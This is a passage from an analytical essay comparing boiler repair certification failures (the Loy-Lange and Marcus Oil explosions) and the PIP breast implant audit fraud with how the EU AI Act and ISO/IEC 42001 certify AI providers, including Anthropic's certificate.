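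A company can keep a record instead. ASME's rule for pressure vessels, which the forum user 99205 (2011) quotes on the American Welding Society's site, requires either a mark at least every three feet along welds in thicker plate or a record, available to the inspector, of who worked on each joint. Los Alamos accepts a drawing or the job's traveler. A record works just as well for tracing a weld as long as the company keeps it, but a stamp stays on the boiler even if the company closes.

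### Why the employer gives the test

Section IX makes each organisation qualify its own welders, rather than simply rely on exam results they carry from job to job, so that it finds out for itself whether they can follow its procedures. The responsible organisation is the one that gives the welder the procedure and decides what he or she welds each day. The Coast Guard's rule for welding on ships' boilers and pressure vessels, eCFR's *§ 57.02-4 Fabricator's responsibility*, makes the company responsible for all its welding. The company must run and pay for the tests, keep the results, and tell the Coast Guard in advance so that an inspector can attend.

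Contractors can avoid repeating tests by qualifying a welder together at one event, and some piping codes let a new employer accept an earlier test if it checks the records and takes responsibility for the welder. Coryell, in *Welding Performance Qualifications*, describes a similar arrangement for steel structures, where welders keep an American Welding Society certificate when they change jobs, but the employer still has to make sure the welder can do its work. Coryell also warns that a pass does not necessarily show how a welder will perform in production, and recommends close monitoring before, during and after the welding.

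A company may be lenient when testing a welder it needs. Until 2019, Section IX did not require the person supervising the test to know anything about welding, and members of ASME's committee remarked that the janitor could supervise it. Companies must now appoint someone with suitable education, experience or training, and reviewers check this when a company renews its certificate.

Gilston (2025) explains in *QG-106, Personnel Performing Supervision of Weld Test Coupons (Procedure and Performance)* that the employer's representative must be present when the welder makes the test joint and cannot leave the supervision to an outside laboratory. Gilston works for Hartford Steam Boiler, the insurer in the Hydrolevel case. The supervisor's qualification never expires, although the welder's does. In a procedure test, a welder with the right knowledge may supervise his or her own weld. These rules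 make the supervision more competent but not more independent of the employer, so the outside inspector and the certificate review remain the main checks on lenient testing.

### Operators of welding machines

In ASME's terms, a welder guides the torch or electrode by hand. A person who runs a welding machine is a welding operator and takes a different test, because manual steadiness matters little when the machine holds the torch.

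The scope of the test depends on how much the operator can change during the weld. In what ASME calls machine welding, the operator watches the arc and adjusts the controls, so the essential variables are the settings that the operator can change and that could cause flaws. In automatic welding, the operator cannot adjust anything once the weld has begun and needs a new test only when the welding process changes. EPRI says the usual reason for testing these operators is that someone still has to set up and load the equipment.

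Operators also have to keep up their practice. Since 2021, companies must track machine and automatic welding separately for anyone qualified in both, even if the welding process is the same. The 2025 edition adds thickness limits for operators who apply protective layers of metal. Previously, only the written procedure set these limits.

For one very simple process, using a small electrical discharge to attach temperature sensors to a vessel, ASME does not require anyone to prove the procedure on a test piece or to examine the technician. The technician must still have a written procedure.

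## The Loy-Lange explosion: a bad repair by a certified company

On the morning of April 3, 2017, a steel tank at the Loy-Lange Box Company in St. Louis burst at the bottom and shot through the roof. The explosion killed one employee and critically injured another. About ten seconds later the tank fell through the roof of a linen company 520 feet away and killed three people. In 2012 a company with an R Certificate had repaired the bottom of the tank, and a commissioned inspector had accepted the repair.

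The fullest account of the case is *Pressure Vessel Explosion at Loy-Lange Box Company* (2022) by the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates industrial accidents and makes recommendations but cannot fine anyone.

### The 2012 repair

Loy-Lange made cardboard and used steam to heat the paper. The tank collected hot water returning from the machines, at about 330 °F and 100 pounds per square inch (psi), and fed it back to the steam generators. It stood upright, 30 inches across and about 17.5 feet long. Its wall and domed ends, called heads, were nominally 0.250 inch thick. The bottom head needed at least 0.2204 inch to hold the tank's rated pressure of 150 psi safely. The designers had included no extra metal for corrosion.

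Oxygen dissolved in fresh water eats pits into steel unless operators remove it with heat and chemicals. Loy-Lange shut down its steam system every night and refilled most of the tank with fresh water every morning. Some of that water probably still contained oxygen, and it stayed in the bottom of the tank, below the outlet pipe. In November 2012 the company's engineers saw water leaking from the bottom head. Loy-Lange called in Kickham Boiler and Engineering, which held an R Certificate.

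Loy-Lange asked for an emergency repair, which Kickham took to mean the work had to be done at once. Kickham did not make domed heads and did not buy one. Its workers cut off the bottom head, removed a 24-inch disc from the middle and welded in a new quarter-inch plate that they had bent to fit. Boilermakers call this a flush patch because the new plate sits in the hole rather than on top of it. The workers left a ring of the old head, about six inches wide, around the patch. They then welded the patched head back onto the tank.

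Loy-Lange's engineers kept the old disc for several years as a memento. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Factual Investigative Update*, they compared its inner face to "the surface of the moon". Kickham maintained that the pits were all in the middle of the head and that the patch had replaced all the corroded metal. Kickham's workers had checked the thickness of the remaining ring by eye, by feel and, as one employee put it, "more with a tape measure than a micrometer".

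Kickham first offered a larger repair 25 days after finishing the small one. It proposed replacing the entire bottom head and the lowest four feet of the tank with steel 3/8 inch thick, 50% thicker than the original. Loy-Lange did not have this work done. By then it had a working tank and a signed form describing the patch as a permanent repair.

### Measurements after the explosion

The old ring broke all the way around, so the patch came away in one piece and the hot water flashed into steam. Investigators then measured the metal.

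| Metal | Thickness in inches |
|---|---|
| Original head and new patch, nominal | 0.250 |
| Required minimum for the head | 0.2204 |
| Old ring at a thin spot in 2012 (probable) | 0.101 |
| Old ring beside the weld, average in 2017 | 0.119 |
| Patch beside the weld, average in 2017 | 0.216 |
| Thinnest spot on the broken edge | 0.012 |

The figure of 0.101 inch is for one spot and 0.119 inch is an average, so the difference does not mean that the ring grew thicker after 2012. The patch lost about 0.034 inch in its four and a half years of service. If the ring lost the same amount, it averaged about 0.153 inch when Kickham welded to it, or roughly 70% of the required thickness. This estimate is rough because corrosion is uneven, but the investigators' early measurements gave similar yearly rates of loss for the old and new metal. In any case, Kickham's claim that the ring and the patch were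 both a quarter of an inch thick in 2012 can hardly be right.

By 2017 the patch had also become slightly thinner than the required minimum, so even a perfect repair in quarter-inch steel would have needed attention by then, although it probably would not have burst. A 3/8-inch head would have had about 0.34 inch left. In a tank that corrodes this fast, someone has to keep measuring the metal after the repair.

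### The certificate

Kickham had passed the review for its certificate, but that did not guarantee its workers would use an ultrasonic gauge on an emergency job. The 2011 edition of the NBIC told companies to remove defective material "until sound material is reached" before fitting a flush patch. It evidently let them decide how to check that the remaining metal was sound.

The tape measure is only part of the explanation. On a tape marked in sixteenths of an inch, the gap between 0.250 and 0.2204 is about half a division, which is easy to miss. But metal 0.101 inch thick is more than two divisions short of a quarter of an inch. The workers probably measured the ring where it was thicker, or saw what they expected to see.

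A company that does bad work can lose its certificate, but this threat is weak when a bad repair takes years to fail. Kickham went out of business in 2016, a year before the explosion.

### The inspector, the leak test and the form

The inspector from Arise, Kickham's inspection agency, approved the job without first examining the tank, set no hold points during the work and attended only the final pressure test. The National Board's rules at the time allowed this. Inspectors had to verify things such as the materials, the welding procedures and the welders' qualifications, much of which they could check from documents, and they could decide which stages of the work to see.

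A hold point just after the crew cut out the disc would have let the inspector examine the freshly cut edge of the ring, which was probably less than half the required thickness in places. An auditor could miss a serious defect in the same way if a law required an outside auditor to sign off on an AI developer but let the auditor choose what to examine.

Kickham and Loy-Lange pressure-tested the tank with water at 110 psi, only slightly above its usual working pressure, and it held. The NBIC required only enough pressure to show that the repair did not leak. ASME's thickness rules include a large safety margin, so a badly thinned head can pass such a test and then lose the rest of its margin to corrosion.

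Kickham stamped the tank with the R symbol, and both Kickham and the inspector signed Form R-1, declaring that the repair complied with the NBIC. Hardly anyone else had reason to read the form. St. Louis did not require companies to file it, and the National Board has no record of receiving it. Washington State collects both the form and the job's traveler, so an official there might have noticed the lack of hold points and asked questions.

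### The city and the insurer

Missouri regulates boilers and pressure vessels but exempts cities with their own ordinances, such as St. Louis. The city's code required a permit to install or repair a pressure vessel, and an inspection every year. Loy-Lange never registered the tank, and the investigators found no sign that anyone had applied for a permit for the 2012 repair.

The city could still have found the tank, because it stood next to a steam generator that the city was supposed to inspect annually. In the tank's 20 years of service, city inspectors visited the steam generators four times, most recently in 2010. The inspection office was short of staff and also inspected heating systems and amusement park rides. It prioritized home furnaces, because badly installed ones had killed people with carbon monoxide.

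City staff also thought boilers were less urgent because the law already required licensed engineers to operate them. One employee called inspecting such sites a "double review". The city was in effect relying on the operators' licences instead of inspecting the equipment. But Loy-Lange's three engineers were licensed to run steam equipment, not to inspect or repair it.

Loy-Lange's insurer, FM Global, did not inspect the tank either. It cited the city's code as the reason, although the code did not forbid insurers from inspecting. In slides for a public meeting, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2022) noted that no one had ever inspected the tank in service.

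### The owner

Loy-Lange had plenty of warning. In 2004 Clayton Industries, which had designed the tank and serviced the steam system, found that someone had welded over a hole in the tank. Clayton recommended an inspection at least three times that year, and the investigators found no evidence that Loy-Lange arranged one. In records from 2008 onwards, 32 of 34 water tests showed too little of the chemical that removes oxygen. After the 2012 repair, staff began draining the bottom of the tank every week, as Clayton's manual had recommended since 1995, but nobody investigated why the tank was corroding.

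On Friday, March 31, 2017, the tank leaked again. The welding company that Loy-Lange called could not come until Monday. Loy-Lange ran the tank for the rest of Friday's shift and started it again at about six on Monday morning. It burst at about 7:20. One of the engineers later told investigators that the tank had been "dripping and leaking like crazy" before, so the engineers had not treated the new leak as an emergency.

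The U.S. Chemical Safety Board concluded that Loy-Lange's failure to control corrosion and Kickham's repair caused the explosion. It listed Arise's acceptance of the repair and gaps in the inspection rules as contributing factors. The board could not rule out that the pressure had risen above normal that morning. The tank's relief valve was set to open at 200 psi, although the tank was rated for only 150, and a large plume of steam had escaped from the building before the explosion. But with so little metal left in the ring, normal pressure could have been enough to cause the explosion.

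Loy-Lange, Kickham, Arise's inspector and the city could each have prevented the explosion, and several relied on someone else. Loy-Lange said its engineers ran the system on the advice of outside contractors, the city relied on the engineers, and the inspector relied on Kickham. Another check does less good if everyone then checks less carefully.

### New rules for inspectors and patches

By 2021 the National Board required repair inspectors to choose inspection points that would give meaningful results, and to look inside a vessel whenever access permitted. In 2022 the investigators objected that an inspector could still accept a repair plan without visiting the vessel, and they recommended more prescriptive rules.

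The next changes came in the National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors' *NB-263, RCI-1, Rules for Commissioned Inspectors* (2024), which became mandatory on July 1, 2025. A repair to defective material cannot start until the inspector has accepted its method and extent. Inspectors must also verify that the company deals with defects as the NBIC requires and uses only calibrated measuring devices. An inspector who waives an optional hold point must record the reason in a diary, which the inspection agency keeps for at least five years.

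These duties still do not expressly include visiting the vessel before work begins, the gap the investigators had pointed out. An inspector who has to choose meaningful inspection points will probably want to see the damage first, but a busy one could apparently still accept the plan without seeing it.

The 2025 NBIC's new text on flush patches is more concrete. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Recommendation Status Change Summary* (2025), the repair company must evaluate the defects and measure the metal next to the patch to confirm that its thickness exceeds the required minimum. The company must also inspect the plate's fit and the tack welds that hold it in place. Under such a rule in 2012, Kickham would have had to measure the ring, and the inspector could have asked for the figures.

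On September 6, 2025, the Chemical Safety Board closed its recommendation to the National Board with the rating "Exceeds Recommended Action". It gave credit for the patch rule, which it had not asked for, and for the National Board's efforts to publicise the case. The rating seems generous because inspectors still don't have to visit before work starts, but the patch rule deals directly with Kickham's mistake.

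It is less clear whether Kickham's work should have counted as a repair. In July 2023 a committee of the National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors (2023) was considering whether a flush patch in the centre of a seamless head was a repair or an alteration under the 2011 NBIC. A ballot within the group handling the question had failed. If the work had been classed as an alteration, whoever signed for the design might have asked how thick the old metal was.

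St. Louis took longer to act. In 2018 it began to allow outside inspectors, and later its own staff inspected only when an owner asked. The city recorded 590 inspections between July 2018 and April 2022, although its code required annual inspections of all 794 boilers and pressure vessels in its records. An owner who had never registered a tank was unlikely to ask for an inspection. In autumn 2025 the city amended its ordinance to require inspections and inspectors' qualifications to follow the NBIC, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2026).

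### Marcus Oil: alterations without a certificate

An earlier explosion in Houston shows what can happen when no such system applies. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Polyethylene Wax Processing Facility Explosion and Fire* (2006) describes how Marcus Oil and Chemical, a wax refiner, cut a two-foot opening in the end of each of four large pressure vessels to install heating pipes, and later welded the openings shut. The company did not use a qualified welder or a proper welding procedure, and it did not pressure-test the vessels afterwards.

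On one of them, a 25-ton vessel called Tank 7, the weld had fused through less than a quarter of the plate's thickness. On December 3, 2004, the weld gave way at a pressure of about 67 psi. Sparks probably ignited the escaping wax and vapour. Marcus Oil had been topping up its nitrogen supply with compressed air, so the vessel held enough oxygen for the flame to travel back in and cause an explosion. The explosion threw Tank 7 more than 150 feet and broke windows up to a quarter of a mile away. Three firefighters and several residents suffered minor injuries.

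In 2006 Texas was one of 17 states that did not require an R stamp for repairs to pressure vessels. Houston applied the NBIC to steam and hot-water vessels, but not to vessels like Tank 7. The investigators thought a pressure test at 150% of the maximum working pressure would most likely have broken the weld. Such a test works well for a weld that is weak from the start, but is much less useful for old plate that is still corroding yet strong enough to pass on the day.

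John Bresland, a member of the Chemical Safety Board, said that the accident at Marcus Oil "would almost certainly not have occurred" if the safety codes had been "required and enforced" (U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2006)). This is plausible, since the codes would have required a qualified welder and a pressure test. But a requirement alone might not have been enough. Houston already required vessels containing inert gas to meet ASME's construction code. The rule covered Tank 7 because Marcus Oil sometimes filled it with nitrogen, but nobody from the city checked that the tank complied. St. Louis also had rules on certificates, permits and annual inspections, and enforced few of them at Loy-Lange.

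### Accident statistics

These two explosions cannot show how often certified companies make bad repairs, because the Chemical Safety Board investigates accidents and does not see the thousands of sound repairs or the bad ones that an inspector rejected. Marcus Oil is also not a fair comparison for Loy-Lange. Marcus Oil lacked a qualified welder, a pressure test, an outside inspector and a safe nitrogen supply, so its accident cannot show how much a certificate alone would have helped.

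The National Board used to publish accident counts. It attributed 1,828 incidents in 2001 and 1,305 in 2002 to human error, a fall of 29%. But these totals combine improper repairs with improper installation, operator error, poor maintenance and boilers that ran low on water. Low water alone accounted for 592 of the incidents in 2002. Such a large one-year fall may also be due more to chance or changes in reporting than to better work.

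To judge the R system, one would need to know how many repairs certified companies carry out, how many of those later fail, and the same figures for uncertified companies. The National Board had about 34.9 million pressure vessels on its register in March 2022, which suggests that fatal explosions are rare. But that number probably includes many vessels that owners have since scrapped, and it does not show how many have been repaired.

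Comparing states that require the R stamp with states that do not would be more informative, if the comparison allowed for differences in industry and equipment age. But a state with no pressure vessel law probably has no officials who count its vessels or record their failures.

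## Audited quality systems: French breast implants, the EU AI Act and ISO/IEC 42001

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer of breast implants, deceived its auditors for more than seven years, whereas Kickham did careless work on one tank. From October 2002 until March 2010, PIP filled many of its implants with a cheap gel it made with industrial silicone, instead of the medical gel in its approved design. TÜV Rheinland, a German testing and certification group, certified PIP's quality system throughout that time.

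PIP's implants also carried the CE mark, by which a manufacturer declares that its product meets EU law. For risky products, the manufacturer must first get an assessment from a notified body, a private organisation that an EU state has designated for this work. The EU's AI Act uses the same arrangement for some AI systems, so it matters how TÜV Rheinland, PIP's notified body, missed the gel.

### What TÜV Rheinland examined

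A manufacturer could choose any notified body in Europe, according to the French health authorities' *Situation update on checking procedures performed by the health authorities* (DGS/Afssaps, 2012). For the riskiest devices, the body audited the quality system at the manufacturer's premises and examined a design file describing the product. It issued a certificate for each and returned about once a year. The manufacturer had to declare any change to the product in advance, including a change of raw material.

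TÜV Rheinland approved PIP's quality system in 1997 and renewed the approval three times, once in the month that PIP began using its own gel. The EU moved breast implants into the highest risk class in 2003, so PIP had to submit its design as well. It did so on February 25, 2004, and TÜV Rheinland certified the design 19 days later. These dates come from the Cour de cassation's *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), a judgment of France's highest civil court. The design file described an implant filled with Nusil, an approved medical gel. The design may well have been sound, but many of the implants that PIP sold did not match it.

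TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit. It never examined business records or had an implant inspected, according to the facts in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017). Before each audit, PIP switched production to the certified process, with the approved gel, and hid every sign of the industrial silicone, as Germany's highest civil court, the Bundesgerichtshof, recounts in *Haftung der vom Hersteller fehlerhafter Silikonbrustimplantate beauftragten Benannten Stelle gegenüber Patientinnen* (2020). The auditors therefore saw a real production line that followed the manual.

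A boiler repair company could deceive the National Board's reviewers in a similar way, but an outside inspector would still have to accept each of its repairs, whereas PIP could sell its implants without an outsider having to examine them first.

PIP was less careful with its accounts. It deleted records of its unapproved gel purchases from the purchasing database but did not invent purchases of Nusil to replace them. Nusil orders fell sharply from 2002. In 2004 PIP bought none, yet made about 20,000 of the implants that were supposed to contain it. Comparing those two figures would have given anyone reason to question what was in the implants.

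### How inspectors found the gel

The first signs came from patients. According to *Les prothèses mammaires implantables PIP* (2013), by the French medical products agency ANSM, a surgeon reported problems, other incident reports increased, and PIP could not explain them to ANSM's predecessor, Afssaps. A member of parliament quoted in Le Quotidien du Médecin counted 5 reports of ruptured PIP implants in 2007, 21 in 2008 and 32 in 2009, and complained that doctors had reported far too few.

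Afssaps inspected PIP from March 16 to 18, 2010. It also told the company in advance, because it wanted to find out why the implants were rupturing and did not yet suspect fraud. One of the two inspectors, Jean-Christophe Born, later described the visit in court, as reported by Le Quotidien du Médecin. The inspectors had brought a photograph of drums of undeclared silicone oil at a PIP site. On the first day they read the design file and toured a production area that looked normal. On the second day, at another site, they looked through the fence and saw containers labelled with a raw material they did not recognise. When they reached the containers a few minutes later, the labels were gone.

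The inspectors eventually found labels for an industrial silicone oil. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, and its head of development said they had used the oil for about a thousand samples. The inspectors had estimated the quantity at nine tonnes, which would have meant about nine kilograms per implant.

Born told the court that without the photograph he might not have found the fraud. The French health authorities' report also doubted that an unannounced inspection would necessarily have caught such an elaborate deception, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin. The Aix-en-Provence appeal court disagreed in *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (2021). It held that surprise visits would have exposed PIP, whose staff hid the gel only when they knew an audit was coming.

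The court is probably right about a visit on an ordinary production day, when PIP would have been filling implants with the wrong gel. But staff who could strip the labels from drums in a few minutes could have hidden a good deal while an auditor waited at reception. Checking the gel purchases would have exposed the fraud even if PIP had months of notice. If PIP had also forged its Nusil orders, a call to the supplier would have revealed the forgery.

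### The Schmitt judgment

Elisabeth Schmitt received PIP implants in Germany in December 2008 and had them removed in 2012. PIP was insolvent by then, so she sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. She argued that its auditors would have discovered the fraud if they had looked at PIP's invoices and delivery notes. The German courts asked the Court of Justice whether EU law required a notified body to check such records, inspect devices or make unannounced visits.

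The Court answered in February 2017 that a notified body had no general duty to do any of these things. The 1993 medical devices directive, which then applied, provided that a notified body "may" visit unannounced and carry out tests. But the Court also held that a notified body had to be alert, and that if it had evidence that a device might not comply, it had to take all the steps necessary to find out whether the certificate should stand.

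The Court added that the notified body's role was to protect the devices' end users. It left national law to determine whether those users could claim damages from a negligent notified body.

Under this rule, an auditor has to look harder only after seeing a sign of trouble, and an auditor who examines little will see few signs. The clearest evidence against PIP was in its purchase records, which TÜV Rheinland had no general duty to inspect. On a strict reading, an auditor who never asked for the records could be legally safer than one who read them carelessly.

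### French and German courts after Schmitt

The French courts held TÜV Rheinland liable partly because its auditors had checked PIP's purchasing department at audits between November 2004 and February 2009. Auditors told criminal investigators that checking the supply of raw materials was one of the first steps in an audit. This is hard to reconcile with the German account, in which TÜV Rheinland never inspected business records, and the difference explains much of why the courts disagreed.

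TÜV Rheinland argued in France that comparing PIP's gel purchases with its implants was complex. PIP bought many materials for many products, so an auditor would have had to pick out the orders for one gel, allow for stocks and cancelled orders, and work out how much gel each type of implant needed. TÜV Rheinland also said that nothing called for the comparison, because PIP's implants had ruptured about as rarely as other manufacturers' between 2002 and 2007. The objection has some force for years when purchases were low, but very little for 2004, when PIP bought none of the gel. In May 2023 the Cour de cassation accepted that this was an obvious anomaly and justified an unannounced visit.

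The same judgment limited TÜV Rheinland's liability. The court in Aix had blamed it for implants sold from April 2001. But PIP did not start the fraud until late 2002, and the auditors could not have noticed the missing purchases before their visit in November 2004. The Cour de cassation sent that part of the case to a court in Lyon. The Cour d'appel de Paris (2021) had also found TÜV Rheinland at fault for only a limited period.

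Schmitt lost in June 2017, when Germany's highest civil court, the Bundesgerichtshof, dismissed her appeal (*Auslegung der Medizinprodukterichtlinie*, 2017). In 2020 the same court ruled on a health insurer's claim for about €50,000 for operations on 26 women. Lower courts had ruled that a notified body could not owe patients anything. The Bundesgerichtshof held that it could, because the law on notified bodies exists partly to protect patients, and sent the case back for the lower court to examine whether TÜV Rheinland had done anything wrong.

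No German claimant seems to have won in the end. TÜV Rheinland's *PIP breast implants* (2023) reports more than 240 German decisions in the company's favour, the last of which became final that autumn, and says that courts in Belgium, Italy and Spain also rejected claims. TÜV Rheinland says that it never tested the implants and that a private body could not have detected the fraud. In a company statement, one of its lawyers said that uncovering fraud was not a notified body's job. The French criminal court treated TÜV Rheinland as a victim, sentencing Mas to four years in prison partly for defrauding the company.

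The compensation is large enough to give a certifier a strong reason to check gel quantities in future audits. In 2021 the court in Aix admitted 13,456 claimants and confirmed a provisional €3,000 for each. It rejected another 6,205 because their papers did not prove that they had the certified model. The same court later made final awards of about €7,000 to €37,000 to 13 test claimants, according to Monitoreamos, a Venezuelan news site whose account relies heavily on the claimants' lawyer. The lawyer estimated that 35,000 others were waiting and expected the total to exceed €500 million.

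### The 2017 device regulation

In 2017 the EU adopted a regulation to replace the 1993 directive. The regulation has applied since May 2021, and its surveillance rules include checks that TÜV Rheinland had not made. As adopted, it required a notified body to audit each manufacturer at least once a year and to make an unannounced visit at least once every five years. During that visit, the body had to test a sample of devices or of unfinished products from the production line, and it could also take samples from the market.

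For the riskiest devices, the notified body also had to test the essential materials. Where appropriate, it had to check that the quantities of material bought or produced matched the number of finished devices, a check that would have caught PIP in 2004.

An auditor of AI could make a comparable check. A model's weights are stored as a computer file, from which the auditor could calculate a short digital fingerprint that changes if the file does. Comparing the fingerprint of the model that evaluators tested with that of the model customers now use would show whether the developer had swapped models. The auditor would need direct access to the developer's servers, and the comparison would not detect new filters or instructions around the model.

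### Which AI systems need a notified body

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classifies AI systems by use. Of the systems it permits, it regulates "high-risk" ones most strictly. These include systems used in hiring, education, credit, policing and border control, and AI that serves as a safety component in products such as medical devices. Under the Act, the provider is the company that sells such a system under its own name, whether it developed the system itself or had it developed.

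Article 17 of the EU AI Act requires every provider of a high-risk system to have a written quality system. It lists 13 elements, including procedures for design, testing, data management, risk management, incident reporting and record-keeping, and a plan for handling modifications. Much of this would be familiar to anyone who has written a boiler repair manual. But most providers judge for themselves whether they have met the requirements.

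| Type of AI | Who assesses it | When the duties apply |
|---|---|---|
| Biometric systems, such as facial recognition | The provider if it fully applies recognised European standards, otherwise a notified body | December 2, 2027 |
| Other stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring tools | The provider | December 2, 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Whoever assesses the product under its own law, often a notified body | August 2, 2028 |
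| General-purpose models | No certification; separate duties for the developer | Since August 2, 2025 |

A biometrics provider can choose assessment by a notified body even if it applies the standards. If the system is for police, immigration or asylum authorities, a public authority acts in place of the notified body.

An amending law, the AI Omnibus, has changed the dates on which the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems begin. It came into force six days before August 2, 2026, when the duties for stand-alone systems were due to start, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists the new dates. National Law Review warns companies against treating the Omnibus as a general pause, since it postpones only part of the timetable.

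### What the notified body does under Annex VII

Annex VII of the Act sets out the procedure for AI systems that go to a notified body. As under the old device rules, the body examines the provider's quality system and the technical documentation. The documentation describes how the provider built and tested the AI system, what data it used and how well the system performed.

The notified body can examine the AI system itself as well as the provider's documents. Where necessary, it can get full access to the training and testing data. It can ask for more tests, and it must carry out adequate tests itself if the provider's tests do not satisfy it. If other ways of checking have failed, it can demand access to the trained model, including its parameters.

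The rules are weaker after certification. The notified body must audit the provider periodically to check that it still applies its quality system, and "may" run further tests on the AI system during those audits. Annex VII does not require unannounced visits, regular samples of the AI system in use, or any check that it is still the one the body assessed. In this respect the AI Act resembles the 1993 directive more than the 2017 regulation, although its drafters could draw on the PIP case and the later rules. National market surveillance authorities can inspect without notice, but Afssaps also had that power and did not inspect PIP between June 2001 and 2010.

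Certificates last up to four years for stand-alone systems and up to five for AI in regulated products.

### Changes after the assessment

The Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". This means a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that either affects the system's compliance with the Act or alters its intended purpose. For example, a company that turns a tool for sorting customer complaints into one for ranking job applicants has changed the tool's purpose, even if the model stays the same.

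Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that keeps learning after release do not count as substantial if the provider fixed them in advance and described them in the documentation for the first assessment. For example, a bank's credit-scoring model might retrain every month on new loans. The provider could specify the data, the method and the limits within which accuracy may vary, and then retrain without a new assessment as long as the model stays within those limits. US regulators have a similar arrangement for medical software.

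ASME's committee sets the limits on essential variables for every welding company, whereas an AI provider proposes its own limits. A notified body can reject limits that are too loose, but under self-assessment, which is more common, nobody outside the company has to agree to them.

A provider under Annex VII must also tell its notified body about any intended change to the quality system, and about any change to the AI system that could affect its compliance or purpose. The body then decides whether it needs to reassess. This power is close to the boiler inspector's power over revisions of the quality manual, but the provider decides what to report. PIP also had to declare any change of raw material.

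Under the transition rules, a high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin comes under them only if its design later changes significantly, although systems for public authorities have a separate deadline. Companies therefore have a reason to launch before December 2027 and then to change little, or to describe their changes as minor.

### General-purpose models and the one-third rule

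Frontier developers train general-purpose models, which the Act does not subject to Article 17 or Annex VII. If another company builds one of these models into a hiring tool, that company has to assess the tool. A separate chapter of the Act requires the model's developer, among other things, to document the model and publish a summary of its training data. A developer whose model poses "systemic risk" must also evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

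Developers can show that they meet these duties by following a voluntary code of practice the European Commission published in July 2025. A developer following the code's safety chapter must write a frontier AI framework and send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model with systemic risk. It must also have independent outsiders evaluate the model, unless it cannot find qualified evaluators or the model is similar to one already shown to be safe. The AI Office can question the reports and enforce the Act's duties, but it does not certify the developer or approve the model before release. The proposed US audits of AI developers would give private verifiers a larger role.

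In the same month the Commission issued guidelines for anyone who modifies another developer's general-purpose model. The modifier takes on a developer's duties, limited to the modification, if the modification uses more than one third of the computing power used to train the original. If training the original took 6 × 10²⁵ operations, the modifier can use up to 2 × 10²⁵ without taking on these duties. If the model has systemic risk and the modifier cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the limit is one third of 10²⁵, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴.

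A test based on computing power is easy to apply and spares small companies that adapt a model for their customers. But it measures danger poorly, because a modifier can train away a model's refusals to help with dangerous requests using a tiny fraction of the original computing power. The Commission's test is like a welding rule that requires a procedure to be requalified when the amount of electricity changes, but not when the type of electrode does. The Commission expected few modifications to reach the limit at first.

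The one-third rule does not apply to the original developer. The guidelines treat everything a developer does to a model after its main training run as part of the same model's life, so the developer's duties continue through each update. Under the code, the developer must update its report to the AI Office if it has grounds to think its case for the model's safety no longer holds. This is a better test than a count of operations, but the developer applies it itself.

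### How ISO/IEC 42001 certification works

A company in any country can also choose to have its handling of AI certified under ISO/IEC 42001, which two international standards bodies published in December 2023. The standard sets requirements for an "AI management system", a quality system for AI with risk assessments, internal audits and management reviews. The organisation must also assess how its AI could affect people and society.

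The organisation first decides which activities, sites and products the system will cover, and this scope appears on the certificate. It then records which of the standard's 38 controls it applies and why it has left out the others. A company that certified only the team running its chatbot could truthfully advertise that it holds ISO/IEC 42001 certification, as could a company that certified everything from training to customer support.

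In the first stage of the audit, auditors check the company's documents and whether it is ready. In the second, they look for evidence that people follow the procedures. A company that passes gets a certificate that lasts three years, as an R Certificate does. Auditors return at least once a year and carry out a full reassessment before the certificate expires.

Auditors work from samples. An auditor might choose a few AI projects, ask for their risk assessments and interview the people who signed them. If 10 of a company's 200 projects lack a proper assessment, an auditor who picks 8 at random has about a 66% chance of missing all 10. A sample of that size can show that a procedure is in general use, but it will often miss the exceptions, which could matter most with dangerous AI models.

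ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, including what their auditors must know about AI. It should make auditors more consistent, but one certificate may still cover a single chatbot team and another a whole company. AI Governance Handbook's *International Standards (ISO/IEC)*, an unofficial guide, therefore overstates the standard's effect when it says that a certificate from one accredited body now means the same as a certificate from another.

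ISO/IEC 42001 also lets the organisation decide how much risk it will accept. An auditor can object if a developer has no criteria for releasing a model, or ignores them, but the standard sets no limits of its own, such as on how much help a model may give with a biological weapon. A developer could therefore release a dangerous model while fully following its certified system.

### Anthropic's certificate

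Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, announced on January 13, 2025 that it had received accredited certification under ISO/IEC 42001. Schellman Compliance issued the certification, according to Times of AI's *Anthropic Achieves ISO 42001 for Responsible AI Governance*. The Cloud Security Alliance's public register has listed Anthropic under the standard since October 2025 (*STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC*, 2025).

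Schellman certified Anthropic's AI management system. In its announcement, Anthropic (2025) described the certificate as independent validation that it had "implemented a comprehensive framework to identify, assess and mitigate potential risks". An ISO/IEC 42001 audit can support the claim that Anthropic has such a framework and uses it, but the standard does not provide an adequacy assessment, which would judge whether the framework reduces the risks far enough.

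Anthropic lists the certificate, along with others for information security and privacy, on a help page about its commercial products, such as Claude for Work and the interface for software developers. It has a separate page for its consumer products and offers copies of its compliance documents on request. Customers can ask for the certificate and read its scope statement to find out whether the auditors looked at how Anthropic trains and tests new models, or mainly at how it runs the commercial service.

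The certificate is not a finding that any Claude model is safe. ISO's general rules for certifiers forbid a company to put the mark of a certified management system on a product, or to suggest that the auditors certified the product. The R stamp, by contrast, goes on the boiler itself. Anthropic has since replaced the models it was selling in January 2025, and the normal audit cycle did not require Schellman to examine the new ones before their release.

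## Certifying makers of software that changes: the FDA and UN vehicle rules

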